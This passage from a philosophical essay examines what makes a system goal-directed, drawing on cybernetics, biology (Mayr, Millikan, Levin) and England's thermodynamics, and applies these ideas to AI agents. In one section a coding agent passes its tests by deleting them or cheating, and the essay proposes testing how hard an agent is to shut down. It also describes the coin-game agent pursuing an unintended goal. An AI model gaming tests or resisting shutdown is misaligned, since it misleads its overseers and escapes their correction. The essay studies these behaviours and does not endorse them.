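where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the temperature outdoors, time is in hours, and $u$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on whenever $T$ is below 20. If it is 5 degrees outside, a room at 20 loses 1.5 degrees an hour and the heater can add 4, so the heater runs for about 22 minutes in every hour. Then someone opens a window, and the rate of heat loss doubles. The thermostat has no information about windows, but the room now cools faster, the error comes back sooner, and the heater ends up running for 45 minutes in every hour. The room stays near 20. On a night of minus 10 with the window open, the heater can't keep up even if it never switches off, and the room sinks to 10 degrees.

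Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose a controller measures the error once a minute and applies a correction $g$ times as large. Each error is then $(1-g)$ times the one before. With $g=0.5$, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then to 1. With $g=2.5$, the same error becomes $-6$, then 9, then $-13.5$. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared machines that overshoot like this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings wider and wider as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient still meant to drink, so a system's failure to reach an end is only weak evidence that it wasn't aiming at that end.

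### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems by two features of their behavior. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. For example, a student shows persistence if she stops to greet a friend and then walks on to the lecture hall, and plasticity if she gets there whether she sets out from her room or the dining hall.

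Nagel's favourite example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. Drinking raises the level and sweating lowers it. The kidneys then adjust how fast they remove water, the muscles adjust how much they release into the blood, and the level returns to about 90%.

Not everything people do on purpose shows persistence and plasticity. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that people often pursue an aim briefly and then drop or replace it. But the more damaging objection is that these criteria count too many things as goal-directed.

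### The marble comes back too

Imagine a marble in a bowl of honey, so that it creeps to the bottom without overshooting. If $x$ is its distance from the bottom, then near the bottom

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-kx$$

where $k$ depends on the shape of the bowl and the thickness of the honey. Now take a climate-control system that heats or cools a well-insulated room in proportion to the error. Its equation is $dT/dt=-k(T-20)$, which is the same equation with $x=T-20$. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, the marble is as goal-directed as the room.

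Rosenblueth and colleagues could try to exclude the marble earlier, because they reserve purpose for "active" behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy stays outside the bird. A soaring bird may well be flying to its nest, so the source of the energy is a poor guide to purpose.

Nagel answered by adding the condition that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble in the bowl fails this condition because its position fixes the force that pushes it back. No law of nature ties the body's water level to the rate at which the kidneys work, so the body meets the condition. The two match only because of how the body is put together.

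It is hard to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries six versions of the condition and finds counterexamples to all of them. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band wrongly qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still qualifies. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the water level. Requiring a complicated causal chain doesn't help either, because a pendulum could hang from another pendulum, with a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

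In his final version, Nagel required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the system's structure and not from laws of nature alone. If we unhitch the speed governor from a steam engine, for example, the balance disappears. Bedau replies that a marble's balance also disappears if we smash its bowl. This seems to me the weakest of his counterexamples. We can cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater and leave both in working order, whereas smashing the bowl destroys the only thing that was pushing the marble back. The two systems do differ in construction, but Nagel doesn't explain why having a detachable controller should amount to having a goal.

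Bedau argues that the marble is not goal-directed because its return benefits nobody. On this view, if the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though the marble would move exactly as before. If Bedau is right, a description of the motion alone cannot determine whether a system is goal-directed. But benefit is an awkward test for AI agents, because the goals that worry people most might benefit no one.

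### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the cybernetic account has trouble with behavior directed at something that isn't there. A cat may crouch at a mousehole after the mouse has died. The cat is surely waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals, and nothing the cat does will end in a catch. Similarly, people have searched for the Holy Grail, and Okasha mentions salmon that head for the stream where they hatched even though it has dried up.

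One reply is that the goal shows in what the cat would do if a mouse came out. That works for the cat, but it is less clear what would count as the right response to the Grail. Another reply is to put the goal inside the system. A thermostat with a broken heater still has its dial set to 20, and the error is the difference between that setting and the thermometer reading, so it doesn't matter that no warm room exists. Okasha prefers a version of this second reply, in which an inner state represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. On that version, however, goals can't be identified by watching behaviour alone.

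Scheffler's other problem is that a system usually returns to many states at once. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps the pipes from freezing and the butter soft, and we need some way to tell which of these is the goal. We can make some progress by testing the candidates separately. If we hold a warm cup against the sensor, the thermostat will let the room go cold, so it regulates the temperature of the sensor. Okasha discusses a natural case, freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that they respond to brightness, although the benefit of moving probably comes from something correlated with brightness, such as avoiding predators. But experimenters can separate only the candidates that someone has thought of. The researchers who trained the coin-collecting agent did not learn that it was heading to the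 right until they moved the coin.

### Measuring it in bacteria and people

The biologist Daniel McShea asks how goal-directed systems are built instead of looking for a definition. In his view, a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger "field" that directs it, such as the food gradient in the water around a bacterium, or the surface of the wall when someone feels for a light switch in the dark. The entity can find its way back after straying because the field is present wherever it strays. This account makes the empty mousehole less puzzling, since a lingering smell could keep the cat there without a mouse. But it doesn't obviously exclude the marble, because the bowl surrounds the marble and guides it from any point on the side.

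Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. If $G$ of an entity's $N$ moves take it closer to the goal, and a random mover would get closer with probability $R$, then persistence is

$$P=\frac{G/N-R}{1-R}$$

A random mover scores 0 on average, and an entity that gets closer with every move scores 1. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of path length against starting distance. It is 1 if each extra metre of distance adds one metre to the path, and 0.5 if each extra metre adds two.

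They applied both measures to film of *E. coli* bacteria swimming along a channel toward a chemical that attracts them. Persistence was around 0.04 along most of the channel, meaning about 52 moves in 100 went toward the chemical. They also had a person search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger from point to point on a grid. Over 40 searches, each extra unit of distance added about 5.7 steps.

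| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a chemical gradient | about 0.04 | 0.71 or 0.50 |
| Person searching for heat | 0.08 to 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Marble in honey (calculated) | 1 | 1 |

The bacteria have two values for plasticity because Lee and McShea drew two imaginary finishing lines across the channel and measured the paths to each. The calculation may overstate the bacteria's plasticity, since it included only those that reached the line in time. Lee and McShea draw few conclusions from the gap between bacteria and people, whose tasks were so different.

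I calculated the last row myself. Every move takes the marble closer to the bottom, and it follows the shortest route, so it gets the maximum score on both measures. A high score therefore can't be what makes a system goal-directed. This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who intend their measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and who say that one has to know where the goal is before measuring.

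### Basins and targets

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* counts the marble as an optimising system. It defines such a system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so on a building site it includes the workers, the bricks and the half-finished house. If someone takes away a wall during the night, the workers will put it back.

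Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts from a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x-0.001\times 4x\,(x^2-2)$$

Starting from 1, the guess goes to 1.004 and slowly rises to 1.414. If we overwrite it with 3, the next value is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if we changed their values like this. Flint's claim that the starting guess can be any number isn't quite right, because the program settles on $-1.414$ if we overwrite the guess with $-1$. The basin is therefore limited, as the thermostat's is on a very cold night.

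The definition excludes some systems, such as bouncing billiard balls and orbiting satellites. If one ball is nudged while several are bouncing around a table, they come to rest in a different arrangement, and a satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one. A ball in a valley qualifies, but Flint calls it a weak case because it copes with few kinds of disturbance. With a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope. Flint sees a continuous range between the two. For Flint, goal-directed agents are only some of the optimising systems, so including the ball isn't a mistake, but the definition doesn't settle which systems are goal-directed. Under "boring optimization", the wiki page *Defining optimization* describes the same difficulty, that nearly every definition includes simple systems that settle into a stable state.

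Retargetability is probably the most useful idea in Flint's essay for this purpose. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change could give it a different target and leave it just as good at getting there. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the ball somewhere else, and turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target temperature. No tiny change will make a marble roll to a new place in the valley. So retargetability separates the marble from the thermostat, which persistence and plasticity couldn't do. But as a requirement it would be too strict for much of biology. To give a tree a different target, such as leaves of another shape, we would have to change the DNA in all its cells.

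### How large a goal

The biologist Michael Levin compares systems by the size of their goals. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe a "cognitive light cone", which marks the largest goal, in space and time, that a system can pursue. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or that it could affect. A bacterium's cognitive light cone covers the sugar nearby, while a person's can include the price of food in the next century. The cone has other dimensions too, and it can extend far in one dimension but not in another. For example, a honeybee may navigate over long distances but plan only a short time ahead.

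Levin is especially interested in groups of cells that pursue a goal none of them could pursue alone, such as rebuilding a lost limb. The best example of plasticity in the paper is the kidney tubule of a newt. Normally 8 to 10 cells form the wall of the tube in cross-section. When researchers made the cells larger by giving them extra copies of their genes, fewer cells joined to form the same kind of tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself, leaving a hole in the middle. The cells reached the same end by a different mechanism, which a marble cannot do.

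But the light cone measures goals we have already identified. Rain that falls in the Andes reaches the Atlantic thousands of kilometres away, so unless some other criterion rules out rivers, a river has a far larger cone than a bacterium. Language models raise the opposite difficulty, because a model can name a goal of any size. If someone asks an agent to stabilise food prices until 2100 and closes the session an hour later, we learn little from the size of the goal in the prompt. We would need to know how distant a disturbance the agent would detect and correct.

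### Disturbing a language-model agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software until it passes its tests. A test of goal-directedness should disturb the loop in which the agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the result and edits again, rather than a single call to the model, which only turns one text into another. Flint similarly denies that a network which simply labels a face in a picture is an optimising system. Without the test results, the agent becomes more like the frog in Rosenblueth and colleagues' example, which strikes at a fly too quickly to correct its aim.

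We could disturb the loop by putting back a bug that the agent has just fixed, renaming a file it needs, or deleting part of its record of its own work. Changing the instruction would instead test whether the agent is retargetable. Because the model's output is partly random, we would have to repeat each run many times, with and without the disturbance, and compare how often the agent succeeds.

Agents differ from marbles because they have a record of past work, a difference these tests usually ignore. A marble in honey moves the same way whether it was pushed to a point or started there. An agent whose record shows that it has already fixed a bug may treat the bug's return as a sign that someone is undoing its work, and try something new. We could detect this by comparing it with a fresh agent that starts with the same files but no record. If the two behave differently, the record caused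 the difference.

It is harder to decide what counts as a return. The agent should get back to the same end, though not necessarily by the same path, and to measure its progress we need a distance from that end. If we used straight-line distance on a map, Romeo could seem to lose progress by walking around the wall, so we would have to use the length of the shortest open route. For software, the number of failing tests is an unreliable measure, because a good repair may break ten tests before it fixes them all, and an agent can bring the number to zero by deleting the tests. "Pass the tests" and "make the software work" are another example of Scheffler's multiple goals. We could separate them by protecting the test files and watching whether the agent repairs the software or looks for another way to cheat.

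In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a goal-directed system to do more than compensate for disturbances. It must also start an action in relation to a goal and end it in a way that makes sense, for instance by registering success and moving on, or by giving up coherently. A coding agent that runs the tests, reports that they pass and closes the task reasonably fits this description. An agent that keeps editing after everything works would score well for persistence but fail this requirement.

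We could then rank several agents on the same task by how much disturbance each can absorb, though the ranking would depend on the disturbances we chose. Flint's robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but a single wrong bit in its memory may disable it, and nothing so small would stop the ball. Someone who wants to know how hard an agent would be to shut down should therefore test it with attempts to shut it down. They could learn a good deal without deciding whether the agent has goals.

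The ranking doesn't establish where goal-directedness begins. Lee and McShea decline to name a cut-off, and the measurements don't provide one. If an agent recovers from 85 disturbances in 100, we still have to decide whether 85 is enough. No minimum score can include the bacterium and exclude the marble, because the marble has the highest possible score on both of Lee and McShea's measures.

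## Teleonomy: goals that come from a program or from selection

Persistence and plasticity describe how a system moves, and by those measures a marble in honey scores higher than a bacterium. Most biologists would distinguish the two by what produces the movement. The bacterium has genes that natural selection has shaped over billions of years, and the marble has nothing similar.

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomic" to biology in 1958 because he thought his colleagues had become too wary of mentioning goals. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them, for fear of implying that the future eggs caused the walk up the beach. Pittendrigh replied that we can describe a system as directed toward an end without claiming that the end causes anything, and he proposed "teleonomic" as the word for such systems. Hennig's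 *Teleonomy* (2011) traces the word to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who used it in 1937 to describe people by what they habitually try to do.

If calling a process teleonomic means only that we may describe it by the state it leads to, the term excludes very little. Hennig points out that even "falling over" describes an event this way, so a vase falling to the floor would qualify.

### Mayr's program

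In 1961 Ernst Mayr proposed restricting the word "teleonomic" to systems that run on a program of coded information, and in 1974 he set out in full the contrast between teleonomic and "teleomatic" processes. A process is teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, and teleomatic if it reaches an end state merely by following physical laws, such as gravity or the second law of thermodynamics. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, gives Mayr's examples of a falling rock and a red-hot iron bar cooling to the temperature of its surroundings, which are teleomatic, and a beaver building a dam, which is teleonomic.

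A program exists before the process it guides, so Mayr's account doesn't require the future to cause the present. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, notes that Mayr acknowledged a great debt to the cyberneticists Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, although their essay contains no notion of a program. For Mayr, the program makes a process goal-directed, and feedback makes it more precise.

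Evolution itself is not teleonomic on this account, because natural selection preserves variants that did well in the past and no program sets its future direction. Evolution can therefore produce systems with goals without having a goal itself.

One of Mayr's examples was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August and flew south. He gave four causes for its departure: the shortening days had made it ready to migrate, a mass of cold air had arrived that day, it ate insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and it had inherited a genetic constitution that made it respond to the right cues. A screech owl nesting nearby lacked that constitution and stayed. By Mayr's criterion the warbler's flight is teleonomic, because an inherited program makes the bird fly south in response to short days and cold.

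Some programs are "open", meaning that experience fills in part of them. For example, a young goose has a genetic tendency to follow a parent, but it accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow.

### Selected effects

The philosophers Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed accounts that rely on history instead of a program. Roughly, Wright held that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so the heart is for pumping. Barandiaran and Rama describe the general theory that a trait's function is the effect it had during natural selection. Here too the causes come first, since what past hearts did explains why there are hearts now.

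Warblers migrate because those that flew south in the past found food through the winter and left more offspring than those that stayed. The purpose of migration is therefore to avoid starvation. But the program behind it responds to day length and cold, and need not contain anything about food. Caged migratory birds become restless in migration season even when they are well fed. Mayr's criterion concerns the mechanism that makes the bird restless, while the selected-effects account concerns why that mechanism persisted in its ancestors.

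The selected-effects account also provides a standard for when something has gone wrong. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so it is failing. A marble's motion provides no basis for saying that the marble is doing badly.

### Every network runs a program

Mayr defined a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. A network's weights are coded information that controls what the network does. If we read "a given end" loosely, a coding agent qualifies, but so do a payroll program and a network with random weights that outputs gibberish. If we read it strictly, we must already know which processes have ends, which is what we wanted to use the definition to find out.

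Mayr included machines, and suggested that the simplest program might be the weight inside a loaded die. The example is risky because if a hidden weight is a program, it is hard to see why the shape of a bowl isn't one. The same marble would then be teleonomic in a bowl that a potter had shaped to bring marbles to the centre, but teleomatic in a natural hollow of the same shape.

Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem goal-directed. Okasha worries instead that the genome isn't really a program, because it is reactive and whether a gene is active often depends on the conditions around it. That worry doesn't apply to a trained network, whose weights are a fixed store of information that a machine reads. Mayr's metaphor is literally true of the network, but it is just as true of every other trained network, so it can't show that one is goal-directed and another isn't.

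Nagel also objected that we can't observe the program in an organism and so must judge its goals in some other way. Okasha answers that how we detect a property is a separate question from what the property is. Engineers can print out every weight in a neural network and still not know what it will pursue. Later writers have tried to make Mayr's criterion more precise by adding how far ahead a system plans.

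### Training as selection

Under the selected-effects account, a network with random weights has no purpose because nothing selected its weights, but training might give a network a purpose, as natural selection gave one to the heart. The evidence about selection is also better than in biology, because a developer can keep the training data and the exact reward formula, while nobody can replay the winters that shaped the warbler.

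Whether training really is a kind of selection depends on the details.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The make-up of a population | One set of weights |
| Source of change | Mutations, which arise whether or not they help | A small step in the direction the slope favours |
| Measure of success | Survival and reproduction | A loss or reward that engineers chose |
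| What carries over | Genes, from parent to offspring | The weights themselves, from step to step |
| When it stops | When the population dies out | When engineers stop the training |

The resemblance is closest in reinforcement learning. Suppose a share $p$ of a population has variant A and the rest has variant B, and that they leave $w_A$ and $w_B$ offspring on average. If offspring take after their parents, then in one generation the share of A changes by

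$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(w_A-w_B)}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average for the whole population. If A starts at 10% and leaves 1.1 offspring to B's 1.0, its share rises to about 10.9%.

Now take an agent that chooses action A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise chooses B, where $\theta$ is an adjustable weight. The actions earn rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, so the average reward is $p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B$. A training step that follows the slope of this average changes the weight by

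$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_A-r_B)$$

In both formulas, the change depends on the difference in success, and it is tiny when A is very rare. Selection can't spread a variant that no animal has, and training can't reinforce an action the agent never tries.

The analogy with selection is weaker when a language model learns to predict text. By Wright's formula, something has a function because of what it, or earlier copies of it, did. A reinforcement-learning agent roughly fits, because it repeats an action more often after that action earns a reward. In text prediction, the computer calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change before any network with the new weights has produced anything. There are no rival networks from which the worse ones are eliminated. One could stretch "selection" to cover this, but the explanation would then rest on what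 a calculation predicted a change would do, instead of what earlier copies had done.

Training also involves foresight, because engineers choose the loss to get something they want. This makes training more like dog breeding than natural selection. But what engineers reward can differ from what they want. If a company rewards a coding agent for passing tests, then on the selected-effects account the agent's purpose is to pass them, and passing them by cheating would fulfil that purpose.

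Relying on history has another odd consequence. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained coding agent. The copy would write the same code and get around the same obstacles, yet on this view it would have no purpose, because it has no past. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a person by chance, and Millikan and Neander accept that such a creature's organs would have no functions. That result is tolerable if we want to know whether a heart is defective, but much less so if we want to know whether an agent will resist being shut down. Hennig makes a related point about Mayr's categories, that a real heart and an artificial one have the same function for different reasons.

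### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin-game experiment, published in 2022, is a good test of the historical criterion because we know exactly what training rewarded. Researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels over 200 million time steps, rewarding it for touching the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin.

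The training formula explains why this could happen. Let A be "head for the coin" and B be "head right". In every training level the two earned the same reward, so $r_A-r_B=0$ and the reward favored neither. If the coin had been elsewhere in a share $q$ of the levels, and an agent heading right had always missed it there, the difference would have been $q$ times the coin's reward. When the researchers did move the coin in a small share of the training levels, the failure became less common.

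Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall earned the same reward, so something else must have determined which one the network pursued, such as its design or how easily it could detect each. Biologists have a similar debate. *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama, 2025) discusses challenges from developmental biology to the view that natural selection is the only adaptive force in evolution. If development also shapes what evolves, a record of what selection favoured doesn't fully explain the result.

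The selected-effects account can still assign the agent a purpose, based on what the agent was selected for. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the idea with a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, the coin game rewarded the agent for touching the coin, and reaching the wall earned nothing by itself. On this account, the agent's purpose is to collect coins, and it malfunctions when it runs past one. This verdict is sensible, and the engineers would probably agree with it, but anyone who used it to predict what the agent would do when the coin moved would have been wrong.

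The same thing happens in animals. Goslings follow because following kept earlier goslings close to their mothers, but a gosling that first sees a person will follow the person. Wright drew the same distinction with the plankton that follow the light. The goal of their movement is constant light, and the movement's function is whatever benefit normally comes with constant light.

Even the purpose can be hard to determine. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly food. Millikan and Neander accept the same evolutionary history, but Millikan holds that the frog's visual system is for detecting food, while Neander holds that it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

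Which part of the history counts can also be unclear. Brown and Young's maze agents often kept a preference from their first round of training after a second round with a different object. If only recent selection matters, as some philosophers hold, their purpose was to reach the second object, and the old preference is a leftover, like the human appendix. If the whole history matters, they had two purposes, and the criterion doesn't determine which one they would follow when the two conflict. A list of what training rewarded isn't enough to determine this either, because the order of training also mattered.

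Language-model agents often get their targets from a prompt, a complication that Millikan's theory can handle. The function of a chameleon's skin is to match whatever is behind it, so the skin is supposed to match a patterned carpet even if no chameleon has ever been on one like it. Similarly, if training rewarded a model for following instructions, then an agent told to reach a certain square is supposed to reach it, even if nobody has named that square before. The grid agent's detour for a useless key then counts as a malfunction, though we couldn't have predicted the detour from the agent's purpose. The researchers behind the coin game found something similar in another game, where agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Agents trained with few keys and many chests kept collecting keys even when there were far more than they could use.

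A history of selection can set a standard for a mechanism and still mispredict its behaviour. The standard depends on which effects explain why the mechanism is there, while behaviour depends on how the mechanism works and its current conditions. Selection requires only that the mechanism did well enough in past conditions, and many mechanisms can do equally well in those conditions but behave differently in others. The training record is still useful for planning a test because it shows what usually accompanied the reward, such as the right-hand wall. A tester can then separate that feature from the reward and see which one the agent follows.

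### Biologists still disagree

Many biologists prefer to avoid attributing goals at all, but a growing group thinks this caution has gone too far. In 2020 Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett wrote that engineers have had a practical science of purposeful mechanisms since the 1940s, and "We suggest biologists catch up". *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 paper that takes the same view, responds to the objection that molecular biology and genetics are sufficient. It argues that if a lower-level account were always better, there would be no reason to stop at molecules, yet nobody expects a model of quantum foam to help design a medical treatment.

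Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They propose a thought experiment for deciding which biological things are candidates for having goals. A thing is a candidate if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being taken out of its place and put down at a random spot in its normal environment. If it works only when someone fits it back into a particular position, any goal belongs to the larger system.

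A human gene fails the test because a cell won't copy it unless it sits in the right place in the DNA. Most organs also fail. A bacterium passes, and so does a honeybee hive, which beekeepers routinely move. Surprisingly, some retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into other parts of the genome, also pass because they carry the instructions for the proteins they need. Others pass only when neighbours that supply those proteins are present.

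Bourrat and Barron treat the usefulness of explaining something by a goal as a separate question. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a short and useful explanation, even though the heart is not a candidate for goal-directedness. Such explanations can also mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which kept them from seeing how much the workers collectively control her.

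They intend their test only for living systems. If we applied it to networks, the coin agent would fail, since its weights do nothing on a computer that lacks the software to run them. A computer worm that spreads between vulnerable machines would do much better, even if it were far less flexible than the coin agent. The test therefore picks out things that can sustain themselves rather than things that pursue a target around obstacles. Some philosophers think a system's own purposes come from its ability to sustain itself.

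Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, grants that agency and purpose can be useful as metaphors and can guide research, but argues that they add little to our understanding of evolution. Svensson holds that apparent agency is "ultimately only" a historical product of natural selection, and that talk of purpose encourages people to see evolution itself as a kind of person. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, similarly reject the claim that the agency of organisms can't be explained by either mechanisms or natural selection.

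Svensson argues against the ideas partly on the basis of their origins. He traces them to Aristotle and German idealism, and notes that large grants from the John Templeton Foundation have supported their revival. This is weak evidence against them. The Foundation describes the task as accounting for living systems without "vitalistic mysticism". The fact that selection produced something also doesn't show that it lacks goals. Mayr thought selection had produced the programs that give organisms their goals. Defenders of agency can also accept a full mechanical explanation and still regard agency as real, just as physicists can explain how water freezes without denying that it does.

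Svensson warns against adaptationism, the habit of assuming that every trait is there because it was useful. The warning also applies well to trained networks, which can acquire preferences that training did not specifically reward. For example, the coin agent's preference for the right-hand wall over the coin earned it no extra reward in any of its 100,000 training levels.

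## Dissipative adaptation: matter shaped by the energy that drives it

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves and pass their traits on to the copies. The physicist Jeremy England has argued that matter can come to suit its surroundings without doing either. When an outside source of energy keeps pushing a large collection of particles, some arrangements respond very differently from others, and England thinks the collection will tend to settle into arrangements whose form reflects that source. He calls this dissipative adaptation because a driven system dissipates energy, or gives it off as heat.

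Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, name hurricanes, sand dunes and snowflakes as possible examples of adapted structures that had no parents. If they are right, we might be able to explain why a system looks purposeful from its history of absorbing and releasing energy, without finding a program or a line of ancestors.

### Why heat makes a process hard to reverse

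The theory starts from the laws governing molecules, which work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Kinesin, for example, is a protein that carries cargo through cells by walking along a filament in steps of 8 nanometres. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (Brown and Sivak, 2019) explains that every forward step has a possible backward counterpart, however unlikely. In equilibrium, kinesin would step backward as often as forward and make no net progress. It moves forward because it uses up a fuel molecule, ATP, and gives off most of the energy as heat.

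We can work out how much difference the heat makes. Let $P(x\to y)$ be the probability that a system goes from arrangement $x$ to arrangement $y$ in a given time, while in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$. In equilibrium, the chance of finding it in an arrangement with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $kT$ is roughly the energy of one molecular jostle. Detailed balance also holds, so moves from $x$ to $y$ are as frequent as moves from $y$ to $x$:

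$$e^{-E(x)/kT}\,P(x\to y)=e^{-E(y)/kT}\,P(y\to x)$$

The heat that the system releases in going from $x$ to $y$ is $Q=E(x)-E(y)$, so

$$\frac{P(x\to y)}{P(y\to x)}=e^{Q/kT}$$

This ratio depends only on the two arrangements, so it still holds when the system is far from equilibrium. A move that releases $5kT$ of heat is 148 times as likely as its reverse. One that releases $20kT$, about the energy in one ATP molecule, is 485 million times as likely. The glass bead that drifts downhill under water follows the same rule, with the heat coming from its loss of height. In 1999 Gavin Crooks extended the rule to systems driven by an outside force. His version compares a path with the same path run backwards, where the changes in the force also run in reverse order.

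### The minimum cost of a copy

When a bacterium divides, its atoms can take an enormous number of different paths, but a biologist sees only that one bacterium has become two. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a rule for large-scale changes of this kind. Call the starting condition I and the final condition II. Averaging Crooks's relation over all the paths from I to II gives

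$$\left\langle e^{-\Delta s}\right\rangle=\frac{P(\mathrm{II}\to \mathrm{I})}{P(\mathrm{I}\to \mathrm{II})}$$

where $\Delta s$ is the total entropy that a path produces, in units of $k$. It consists of the heat released divided by $kT$, plus the change in the system's internal entropy, which measures how disordered the system is. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so

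$$\frac{q}{kT}+\Delta s_{\text{int}}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{I}\to \mathrm{II})}{P(\mathrm{II}\to \mathrm{I})}$$

where $q$ is the average heat and $\Delta s_{\text{int}}$ is the change in internal entropy. Now suppose that each member of a population makes copies at a rate $g$ and falls back into its raw materials at a rate $\delta$. In a short time $dt$ the two probabilities are $g\,dt$ and $\delta\,dt$, which gives England's bound:

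$$\frac{q}{kT}+\Delta s_{\text{int}}\;\ge\;\ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

England applied this to an RNA molecule that copies itself about once an hour. RNA in water breaks down with a half-life of about 4 years, or 35,000 hours, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. If internal entropy hardly changes, making each copy must release at least $10.5kT$ of heat, which England gives as 7 kilocalories per mole. The real reaction releases about 10. The minimum is higher for a more durable molecule. DNA lasts around 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole, so DNA could not copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed.

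For the bacterium *E. coli*, England had to estimate the chance that a newly made cell would turn back into food. He reasoned that this reversal must be less likely than all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in the cell's proteins breaking by themselves, given that each bond lasts about 600 years and the cell divides every 20 minutes. This gives a minimum heat of about $42kT$ per bond. The measured heat is $220kT$ per bond, less than six times the minimum. A 2012 draft had put the ratio at less than three.

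In that draft, England wrote that as physicists "we cannot attribute any more agency to the atoms of the bacterium" than to those in the sugar it eats. He imagined showing every possible arrangement of the atoms to a microbiologist, who would count the live bacteria in each. The bound then gives the minimum dissipation required to get from one bacterium to two. But the microbiologist supplied the categories, and someone else could have sorted the same arrangements by the number of air bubbles. This seriously limits the bound as a criterion for goals, because we have to choose the end state before we calculate, as we did with the camera's position in Fermat's account of light.

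### Dying is not copying in reverse

England's bound seems to connect how fast a population grows, how fast it dies and how much heat it gives off. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such connection can exist. The bound's derivation defines decay as a replicator turning back into exactly the materials it came from, which doesn't happen at a constant rate per replicator.

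Suppose a molecule X can form from a raw material A either unaided or with the help of an existing X, and both processes can run backwards. Because both have the same overall effect, thermodynamics fixes the same ratio of forward to backward events for each. If that ratio is 1,000 and one X an hour turns back into A unaided, then A must turn into X unaided 1,000 times an hour. For X to be a replicator, assisted copying must be much faster, say 100,000 times an hour, so copying runs in reverse 100 times an hour. Nearly all of the decay is therefore copying in reverse. This requires two molecules of X to meet, so it speeds up with the square of the population, and there is no fixed decay rate to put into the formula.

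Real replicators usually break down into something other than what they were built from, and then growth and decay are separate processes that need not constrain each other. For RNA, England used the rate at which water splits the molecule, assuming that true reversal would be slower. But Kolchinsky notes that when one by-product of copying is plentiful, reversal can take as little as a minute per unit of RNA, compared with about 4 years for splitting by water. For *E. coli*, if one uses the rate at which cells actually die, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than the use of a single ATP molecule produces. By England's estimates, a division actually produces about $3.3\times10^{11}$ units, more than 40 billion times that minimum.

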